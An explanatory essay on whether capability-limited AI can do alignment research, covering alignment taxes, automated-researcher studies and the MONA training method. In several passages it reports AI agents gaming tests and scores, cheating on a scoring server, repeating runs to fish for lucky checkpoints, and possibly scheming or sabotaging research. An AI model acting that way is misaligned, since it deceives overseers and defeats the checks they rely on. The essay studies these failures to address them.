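# The safety-performance trade-off in capability-limited AI

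## The question and the terms it needs

Developers can make an AI system safer by restricting it. They can change what its training rewards, keep its behaviour close to human behaviour, confine it to a narrow task, or give it less general ability than they could. A system restricted in one of these ways for safety is a capability-limited system. The restriction may make the system less able, and this exchange of ability for safety is the safety-performance trade-off.

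The most important possible use for such systems is helping to make stronger AI safe. Developers today check an AI's behaviour largely by reading what it produces. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and earlier at OpenAI, writes that he expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once people no longer understand what their models are doing. Somebody has to find replacements, and AI systems could do part of that work. The question is whether an AI that is less capable than it could be, but easier to trust, would still be good enough to help.

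Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether language models could help to align themselves. In a later experiment, it had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual safety training. Sonnet 5 is the weaker model, scoring below Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. It tested more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

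That is encouraging, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much a restriction reduces performance. Sonnet 5 was a weaker model, and nobody had restricted it to make it easier to trust. In existing tests, the model also received feedback at every turn on whether it was making progress, which isn't available in much of alignment research. An AI doing safety research can also misbehave. In about 1,600 transcripts from the wider study, a monitoring model found 39 attempts at cheating (2.4%).

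### How developers train AI systems

Most current systems start with pretraining. A neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. People wrote most of those documents, so *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on safer training, counts pretraining as a kind of imitation learning. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. Given enough recordings of a good driver, the system learns to do what that driver would do next, but the method doesn't push it to drive better than the driver.

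Reinforcement learning supplies that push. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded behaviour more likely. When a task takes several steps, the usual aim is to maximize the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an action that earns nothing now but leads to a reward of 10 two steps later is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so training favours it over an action that earns 5 at once. If γ is 0, later rewards don't count, so training favours the action that earns 5. Researchers call this myopic optimization. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find long plans that no person has ever carried out, which explains both its power and much of the worry about it.

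In chess the rules determine who has won and so who gets the reward, but in conversation or office work an overseer has to judge, and the overseer may be a person, a team or another model. Overseers make mistakes, and training rewards models for exploiting them. Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. For example, models that learn from human ratings tend to tell users what they want to hear. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often gamed the tests meant to check its code. Developers mostly respond by patching the reward when they notice bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this works only while the overseer can notice the behaviour.

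Noticing is harder with agents. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal and sees the result of each before choosing the next. A model that spends a day running experiments on a computer is clearly an agent, while one that answers a single question is hardly an agent. A long series of actions gives the overseer more to check, and an early action can interfere with the tools the overseer will later use for checking.

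Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Alignment research looks for ways to achieve this, including for systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The most extreme such system would be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 passage on an "ultraintelligent machine" appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then be relying on the machine they need to control for advice on how to control it. Those who propose using capability-limited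 systems want to get that advice earlier, from a weaker machine.

### Performance against evidence of safety

Farquhar and colleagues define a safety-performance trade-off as a choice to "knowingly accept a possible reduction in observed performance to improve potentially unobservable properties". Observed performance is the score that developers can measure, and reward hacking can inflate it. In one of the paper's coding experiments, the restricted agent earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary one but did better on tests that neither agent had seen. The properties that improve may be unobservable because developers cannot check how a system would behave in a situation that has not yet come about. A restriction can give them a better reason to expect that it would behave well.

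The same paper describes a Pareto frontier, a term from economics for the set of options that no other option beats on every count. One axis is an agent's capacity for "novel excellence", meaning good solutions that people would not have found. The other is the strength of the evidence that its actions have good consequences. Three imaginary systems show how the frontier works:

| System | Research tasks done well | Justified confidence that it is safe |
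|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 95% |
| C | 65% | 80% |

B is better than C in both columns, so a developer who cares only about these two things has no reason to use C. Economists would say that B dominates C. The developer does have to choose between A and B, since A does more and B is easier to trust. Both lie on the frontier. Replacing C with B sacrifices neither performance nor confidence, so a safety method that does this involves no trade-off. Replacing A with B lowers performance by 20 points and raises confidence by 35 points.

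Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the job. If useful alignment research requires a system that does 60% of the tasks well, B is capable enough. If it requires 85%, only A is, and nobody has good grounds for trusting A. The answer also depends on how much harm the system could do. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their own method on the systems of early 2025, arguing that those systems could not yet do enough harm to justify the trade-off.

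The right-hand column measures evidence, so System A may be perfectly harmless. But its developers have no good way to find out, and a 40% doubt about a system with access to a laboratory's computers is serious even if the system turns out to be harmless.

### Bostrom on stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a blunter version of the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the ways of controlling a very capable AI into motivation selection, which is meant to give the AI acceptable goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. One form of capability control is "stunting", which means running the AI on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or withholding information from it.

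Stunting poses a dilemma, as John Danaher explains in a summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. An AI that is stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, but one that is stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome its handicaps, perhaps by making itself more intelligent. Withholding information is also less secure than it looks. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that receives only facts about peptide chemistry. It might still infer a good deal about the instruments that produced those facts, the state of human science, and the people who did the work.

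He also objected that a heavily stunted AI, though certainly safe, does nothing to stop somebody else from building an unstunted one a little later. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* makes the same objection, comparing capability control to a slowdown in AI research that buys time without solving the problem. It replies that a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its makers' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation, either of which would make the extra time more valuable.

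The dilemma establishes that there are two ways to fail, but not that every level of ability leads to one of them. Bostrom allowed that stunting could help during development, for instance by letting researchers test an AI at several levels of ability as it becomes more capable. His argument also treats ability as a single quantity, and a question in the guide is whether it matters that an AI will have many abilities at different levels. It might matter a lot, because a system could be excellent at designing experiments and poor at deceiving people or breaking into computers. However, nobody can assume that these abilities are so easy to separate.

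### Three alignment taxes

Researchers usually use the term "alignment tax" for the extra burden of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. According to the forum entry *Alignment tax*, developers in the worst case must either deploy an unaligned system or go without any benefit from AI, but the actual tax is probably somewhere between that and zero. Around the end of 2022, Leike divided the idea into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

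A *performance tax* is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned model scores less, the difference is the tax. Leike preferred to express it in computing power: how much more must the aligned model use, when answering, to get back to Z? If it always needs two attempts, with the better one kept, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it makes 1.3 attempts on average and the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case, which counts the first attempt as an extra one.)

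A *development tax* is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing, and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that it was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of that language model.

A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay that aligning a model adds before its release. The full sequence of alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could get a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse data and code. He warned against extrapolating from this, since more capable models would at some point need different techniques.

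Taxes can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which tries to help, to those of the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which only continues text. But this finding concerns usefulness to ordinary customers, and it does not imply that every restriction has a negative tax. Measuring the tax in computing power assumes that enough attempts will bring the aligned model back to Z. This assumption fails when a restriction rules out a kind of solution altogether, because more attempts will not produce it. For research, where one unusual idea can be worth more than many competent ones, this loss may well be larger than the loss that more attempts can recover.

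### The case for a workable range

The workable range is the set of ability levels, if there are any, at which a system is good enough for alignment research and not yet too dangerous to use. The argument that developers could find such a range and use it rests on four premises:

1. Alignment research needs only a certain level of ability, and that level is below superintelligence.
2. A restricted system can reach it.
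3. At that level, and under that restriction, the danger is much smaller than the danger from an unrestricted superintelligence.
4. Developers will bear the cost.

The nearest published idea is the "sweet spot" that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *AI for AI safety* (2025). AI systems in this zone are capable enough to radically improve safety research, the measurement of risk and society's ability to hold AI development back, but they have no way to disempower humanity. Whether a system falls inside the zone depends partly on its surroundings. Better computer security, for example, can widen the zone by letting people use a more capable system without giving it a route to power. The zone can also differ between kinds of work, since AI may be good enough to help governments negotiate before it is good enough to do alignment research. Carlsmith is not certain that people will benefit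 from the sweet spot, and he is even less confident that they could stay in it for long. Stopping there would be frightening, because the systems are close to being dangerous and could probably speed up the development of their own successors.

Leike supports the first premise by arguing that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. The nearer goal is a model that does alignment research as well as today's researchers do, and that they trust to do it well. Its work would fall within its overseers' expertise, so they should be able to check it. He adds that if people could eventually align a superintelligence, a model at human level could too. This argument leaves largely open how long the work would take, and time may be short.

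Others think the range is empty, or at least that nobody has reached it. Carlsmith describes the view that AI labour will stay unhelpful, unsafe or both until human researchers have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. As he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, go further and believe that even human researchers would first need their own abilities enhanced. More moderately, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that current alignment is not yet good enough to hand the research over to AI, because dishonesty, reward hacking and weak resistance to deliberate attack remain unsolved.

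Much of the difficulty comes from tension between the premises. A tighter restriction makes the third premise easier to defend but the second harder. It also tends to increase the performance tax, which makes the fourth harder to defend, though Leike argues that this tax matters less in alignment research than in a market where customers can switch to a rival. All four premises have to hold for the same system at the same time, so it is not enough to find one restriction that is safe and another that preserves ability.

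Developers could place the restriction at any of four points:

- **The objective.** Training can reward each action only for its immediate score, as in myopic optimization, or can add an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, as in the method that Farquhar and colleagues call MONA.
- **Distance from human behaviour.** Developers can train a system by imitation alone, or can allow further training and penalize it for straying from what people, or a trusted earlier model, would do.
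- **Breadth and agency.** They can build a system that is excellent in one field and ignorant of others, or one that answers questions and makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Overall capability.** They can agree on a ceiling for general ability and decline to train or use any system above it.

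## How capable an AI must be to do alignment research

The first premise is that useful alignment research doesn't require a superintelligence. If it did, restricting a system for safety would defeat the purpose.

### A minimal viable product

In software, a minimal viable product is the simplest version that customers can use. In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed an equivalent for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research that will align its more capable successors. He thought it would have to be more capable than the models of the time but not smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. He also found it much easier to judge whether an idea about alignment was promising than to come up with one. If that is generally true, people could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep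 the best.

Leike's product could be useful without access to the open internet, and it would not need to reveal all the information it had, as long as it sometimes gave useful help. He worried most that a similar system might speed up AI development more than alignment research, because the two involve such similar daily work. In 2023 OpenAI made the idea the plan for a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to build a trustworthy, human-level alignment researcher, use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, and finish within four years.

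*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets a higher and more exact standard, which requires an AI to safely perform all the intellectual tasks in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A model that writes excellent code but can't tell which experiment is worth running would not meet this standard, though it could still be useful in Leike's sense. Carlsmith argues that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build this system first and then have its help. They could review its work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem, without having to hand everything over.

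### Research that people can check

How hard the bar is to reach depends partly on how well people can judge the results. Some tasks have a numerical measure of success, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. What Carlsmith calls normal science requires fuzzier judgments, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data. Physicists and biologists have still made a lot of progress that experts agree on, because they can use experiments and mathematics to correct their mistakes. In conceptual research, people have neither and can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

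Alignment research includes both empirical and conceptual work. Researchers can count how often a model flatters its users, or train a model to write insecure code and see whether it starts to misbehave in other ways. But an argument that some training method will still work on a system far more capable than any in existence is conceptual, at least until somebody can test it. Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check its results, not by the kind of thinking that produced them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research, since physicists could test its predictions.

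Experimental and conceptual research are not cleanly separate. Even in an ordinary laboratory, it takes conceptual thinking to notice when an experiment doesn't measure what its designer thinks it measures. A researcher can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper rests on a mistaken assumption, but a report that the paper is missing nothing gives the researcher no specific claim to check.

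Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances, mostly by doing much more of the current kind of empirical work. Automated empirical researchers could then improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, they could train a model without recent string theory results and test whether physicists from other fields could reproduce those results with its help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

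The plan can fail even if the models are capable enough. People may judge the research poorly and reward work that appeals to their biases or exploits flaws in their tests. The models may be scheming, which means hiding their aims from their developers to pursue them later, and could sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Laboratories may also fail to provide the necessary resources. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train models on, and the research would need computing power, staff and, above all, time. Carlsmith considers such shortages extremely serious and has no clever solution to them.

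### What speed and numbers can replace

Leike's million ideas assume that quantity can make up for quality. Suppose that a mediocre researcher has one good idea in every thousand. The chance that N independent ideas include at least one good one is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

which is 63% for 1,000 ideas and over 99% for 5,000. If each idea takes an hour to test and 1,000 copies of a model work side by side, they can get through 5,000 ideas in five hours.

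Someone still has to recognize the good ideas. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a test passes every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, one good one and about ten bad ones will pass on average, and out of a million, about 1,000 good ones and 10,000 bad ones. Only about one in eleven of the ideas that pass is good in both cases, and only a better test can raise that proportion, however many ideas are produced. Running more copies of the AI also can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week.

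The calculation also assumed that the ideas were independent, which copies of one model may not provide. This does most harm when the copies check each other's work. Imagine 10,000 copies reviewing a safety test that has a serious flaw. Suppose that 95% of such flaws are ordinary, and each copy has a separate 10% chance of noticing them. The remaining 5% fall into a blind spot that training gave to every copy. Perhaps none of them would think it odd for the test to sit in a file whose name tells the tested model what is going on. If n copies review the test, the chance that they all miss the flaw is

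0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ

| Copies reviewing the test | Chance that all of them miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% |
| 10 | 38.1% |
| 100 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% |

The first hundred copies catch nearly all the ordinary flaws, and the other 9,900 add almost nothing. Approval from all 10,000 copies is no evidence that the work is free of flaws in the blind spot, however impressive it looks. One human reviewer who notices 30% of those flaws would reduce the risk to 3.5%. A different model might also help, unless it learned the same habits from the same training data.

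### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic published two studies of automated alignment researchers in 2026, and both gave the agents a score to improve. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher has to find a training method that lets the student do better than its teacher. The measure is "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

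PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student would reach if it learned from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the best score is 80%, then the PGR is 0.75.

Each agent had its own workspace, a vague starting direction, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned the PGR for anything it submitted. Two of the human authors had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

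The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. Results on new data are a better guide. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of extracting the model's judgements caused this.

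Without the starting directions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Detailed instructions on how to work made them perform worse. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up.

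Anthropic suggests that AI agents might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work, by running many cheap experiments. The hard part of alignment research would then be evaluating ideas, since the agents could supply plenty of them. But Anthropic cautions that the agents are not general-purpose alignment scientists, because it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success.

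*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the second study, from August, contains the experiment in which Sonnet 5 repaired an early Opus 4.8. In the main part of the study, agents running Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score that combined three to five tests. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

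For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

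The agents' methods were similar here too. On flattery, 98% of them used the same basic technique, which the agents had taken from the published literature. The methods may also have weakened the model's other abilities. The study rejected those that clearly did, but its check could miss a drop of around ten points. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but all ten scores are unlikely to have moved in the same direction by chance.

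### Research without a score

The agents do much worse when nobody gives them a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to two agents, one question each. Both agents ran Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well on the ten faults. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. One received an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

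The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded they were false, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Still, the agents seem to have failed because they could not tell whether they had answered the question, not because they lacked technical skill.

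Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test that fell in between, where models could choose their own method but the result was measurable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models tried to match a method that people had recently invented for training a model on its own past mistakes. Neither model had seen the method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch had allowed for its slower training, or 35% on a generous reading. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This was also the most common form of cheating in Anthropic's August study, where a monitor was looking for it. In Epoch's test, people had to read the write-ups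 themselves to find out that the methods did little or were not new.

Newer models that probably had the invention in their training data did better but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are still obstacles. This seems to conflict with the finding that agents could do all the engineering in the two unpublished projects. Perhaps writing code that runs is much easier than getting a new method to work, which takes many small judgements about what went wrong.

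These results go out of date quickly. In November, the evaluation group METR reported that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) is more hopeful. It describes teams of agents producing candidate results in several unrelated fields without human ideas, though it is still unknown how many will survive review.

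### How honest researchers could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the plan could end in disaster even if the agents do improve and none of them is scheming. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates how likely the new system is to be scheming. If the estimated likelihood is low enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps to assess its successor. The danger is that developers could deploy an unsafe system because of an assessment that is convincing but wrong.

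Such an assessment depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly. Nobody can safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers test substitutes, such as a weaker model or an artificial scenario, and someone must then judge how well the results apply to the real system. People can misjudge such evidence, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Later experiments and theories corrected that mistake, but in alignment the correction might come only after developers had deployed a dangerous system.

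Alignment research also requires combining the evidence from different studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is 20% before any of the research, and that an honest model passes all ten experiments while a scheming one has an even chance of passing each. If the experiments are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case any model would pass all ten, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 2.5%. That is about a hundred times higher, even though every experiment was carried out correctly.

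Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with AI. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read. Eventually, a way to align superintelligence might depend on arguments that no human can follow.

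Testing the agents' work more rigorously doesn't entirely solve this problem. *Automation collapse*, an essay on the same plan, considers an AI that invents a training method while people check only how the resulting models perform in tests. To trust those tests, people need a good argument that any unsafe model would fail them. But if they have that argument, they have already designed a safe way of producing capable AI, with the automated researcher as one of its parts, and in that sense the automated plan "collapses" into a human-written one. People could instead read and check the AI's own reasoning, but that may require strong models and reviewers who can follow what the models write.

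Even so, a human-designed scheme with AI filling in the details could go much faster than people alone. According to the essay, it needs only the same scrutiny as any other safety method. The essay also recommends looking for a version with less automation. Instead of using an AI researcher with broad discretion, developers might train one model only to search for situations in which another misbehaves. This narrower job is easier to analyse, and a weaker model might be able to do it.

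### Replies

Chen and colleagues respond to Bowkis and colleagues by using only tasks where an objective test can show whether a fix works. This is a fair defence of their own experiments, but it means that whoever chooses the tests must make the difficult judgement. They acknowledge that the agents cannot work on a fault nobody has thought to test for.

Leike's reasoning in 2022 suggests the broader reply that the problem is not specific to automation, because people who can't recognize a good solution even with AI help won't recognize one from a human colleague either. Carlsmith agrees only in part. People judging a colleague's paper usually also know that the colleague was trying to get it right, and they may not know this about an AI. He compares this to a detective listening to an alibi. A long, consistent story is good evidence from a suspect who couldn't have invented it, but poor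 evidence from a superintelligence.

If a system is less able to construct a convincing falsehood, its convincing work is stronger evidence. This seems to be one of the better arguments for limiting capability. Carlsmith, like Leike, points out that people only need to judge work at the level of human experts. They could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to predict its behaviour on problems they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the two leading approaches, but point out that nobody can confirm the prediction without some way of judging the hardest problems. The other approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge AI, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Existing versions have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are related, as in the example of the ten papers.

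### What each part of the work requires

How capable an AI must be depends on the alignment research task. The levels in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Part of the research | How people can check it | Ability it seems to need | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Run it again | A competent engineer | Agents did this unaided in both projects of Kirgis and colleagues |
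| Fixing a fault that has a good test | Score it on new tests | Moderate, with many cheap attempts | Agents beat the human baselines of Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues |
| Inventing a method as good as a recent human one | Measure the gain | A strong researcher | 15% of the human gain in Epoch's test |
| Choosing a question and knowing when it is answered | Expert review over days | A strong researcher with good judgement | Clear rejections in both projects |
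| Conceptual work on systems that don't yet exist | Argument | A top human expert | No reliable measure |
| Deciding that a more capable system is safe | No safe direct test | At least a top human expert, with independent checks | People still make the decision |

Current models are already good enough for the work in the first two rows, and a restricted model would not have to be the best available to be useful there. Running models faster and in more copies helps most in these rows, because wrong answers are easy to detect. It helps less and less further down the table, because extra copies can't make up for not knowing whether the question has been answered.

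The last row is the weak point of the first premise. Carlsmith allows that work at the level of top human experts might not be enough to align a superintelligence, however much of it is done, even with help from somewhat more capable systems along the way. In that case people would have to do without superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers. A more capable AI can also make more convincing mistakes in its research, so raising its ability won't make the final safety decision easier unless people also get better at checking its work.

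## Training without reward for later outcomes

When people can't check all of an AI's work, training will sometimes reward work that only looks good. Farquhar and colleagues address this by changing the training rather than improving the checking. Under their method, MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for a long plan unless the overseer can see in advance why it should work. MONA restricts only the objective and leaves the model's size, knowledge and tools unchanged, so it is a fairly direct test of the second premise, that a restricted system can still be capable enough for alignment research.

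### Where the foresight comes from

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step 1 with its immediate reward, r₁, and with the later rewards too, while myopic optimization counts only r₁. An agent trained myopically would learn little on a long task, because early steps usually bring no reward. A researcher who has just designed an experiment hasn't yet found anything out. MONA therefore maximizes

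r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the overseer's approval, a score for how useful the action seems likely to be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this score without waiting to see how the task turns out. At step 2, training maximizes r₂ + A₂, and nothing that happens then changes the credit for step 1.

In a post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can learn foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces it through optimization, by reinforcing whatever sequences of actions ended well, whether or not anyone knows why they did. In MONA, the foresight comes from the reward, because the overseer considers an action's likely future effects when scoring it. A MONA agent still sees the results of its earlier steps and can respond to them.

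The post compares the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. People can judge the agent's actions only while it stays in the light. Scalable oversight is meant to widen the beam, while MONA is meant to ensure that training never rewards the agent for leaving it. The two methods work well together because an overseer with better help can approve more kinds of plans.

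Farquhar and colleagues credit the idea to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had proposed training agents on approval years before their paper. A related method, process supervision, also scores each step of an agent's work, but developers who use it often still train on the sum of all the scores and the final result. An agent can then get a high total by accepting a slightly lower score now in return for a much better result later, which is how many cheats work.

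In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a June 2025 episode of the AXRP podcast, Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, pointed out to Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, since people rate one response at a time. The restriction starts to matter when agents work for longer. Trainers might let an agent work for an hour and then judge whether it has a good approach, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

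### A worked example

Suppose an AI first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Nobody has an independent way to check the program, so the reward for the second step depends on how many of the AI's own tests it passes. An overseer marks the tests before the program exists. With invented numbers out of 10, the two options look like this:

| Tests the AI writes | Overseer's mark for the tests | Later reward for the program | Sum | True quality of the program |
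|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Trivial | 6 | 10 | 16 | 1 |

The trivial tests are correct but incomplete, so the overseer marks them only slightly lower than the thorough ones. But a program that does almost nothing will pass them all. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the overseer's mark to the later reward and favours the trivial tests by 16 to 15. MONA leaves out the later reward and uses only the immediate reward r₁ and the approval A₁. Since r₁ is zero while there is no program and A₁ is the overseer's mark, MONA favours the thorough tests by 8 to 6. Both methods use the same feedback. MONA needs the overseer only to rate the trivial tests slightly lower, not to notice that they are the start of a cheat.

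If the tests in the bottom row were brilliant instead of trivial, but rested on an insight that the overseer doesn't follow, the true quality of the program might be 10 instead of 1, with the other numbers unchanged. Ordinary training would still favour the bottom row by 16 to 15, and that row would now have the better program. MONA would still favour the top row by 8 to 6, and so lead to the worse program.

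MONA avoids the fraudulent tests without detecting the fraud, and because nothing in the feedback separates them from the brilliant tests, it misses those too. An agent trained with MONA would choose the brilliant tests only if the overseer came to understand them and raised the mark above 8. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would have difficulty finding AlphaGo's Move 37, a famous move in the game of Go that surprised human experts. If understandable plans are weaker in general, the loss in performance could be large.

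### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument precise with a theorem about incentives. An agent has a "control incentive" over some part of its situation if it could score higher by controlling that part directly. Theorem 3.1 concerns the action at step *i* of a task with *T* steps:

- **Under ordinary reinforcement learning**, the agent has a control incentive over every state and every reward from step *i* to step *T*. A state is the situation at a given step.
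- **Under MONA**, it has a control incentive over the state at step *i*, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It has none over the states and rewards from step *i* + 1 onwards.

The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A control incentive over X exists if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the action, through X, to a reward that counts towards the action's score. In ordinary training, the action affects the present state, which affects the next state, which affects the next reward, and every reward counts. In MONA, later rewards don't count, so no chain through a later state leads to a reward that counts.

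Under MONA, an agent that disables a sensor at step 9 to collect an undeserved reward at step 10 gets no credit for the sabotage. But the agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so training can reward it for misleading the overseer within a single step. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, and a model may behave badly for other reasons.

The paper has two further results about ability. Both assume that training works perfectly and that the approval for an action equals the reward some expert would expect to earn by taking over afterwards. First, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the action that would leave the expert best placed. For example, if the expert's usual first step leads to an average reward of 10, but a different first step would lead the expert to 13, a perfect imitator earns 10 and the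 MONA agent earns at least 13. Second, if the expert is already perfect, so is the MONA agent.

MONA can therefore beat imitation learning, at least on the measured reward. The proofs assume that the overseer can accurately value the situation after each possible step. This is hard in research, because an overseer who could do it perfectly would already know which experiments were worth running.

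### Three small experiments

The paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that use language models, both methods receive the same feedback. In the coding experiment, which inspired the worked example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model marked the tests for validity and correctness, and this mark counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds, and then checked the programs against good tests they had kept back.

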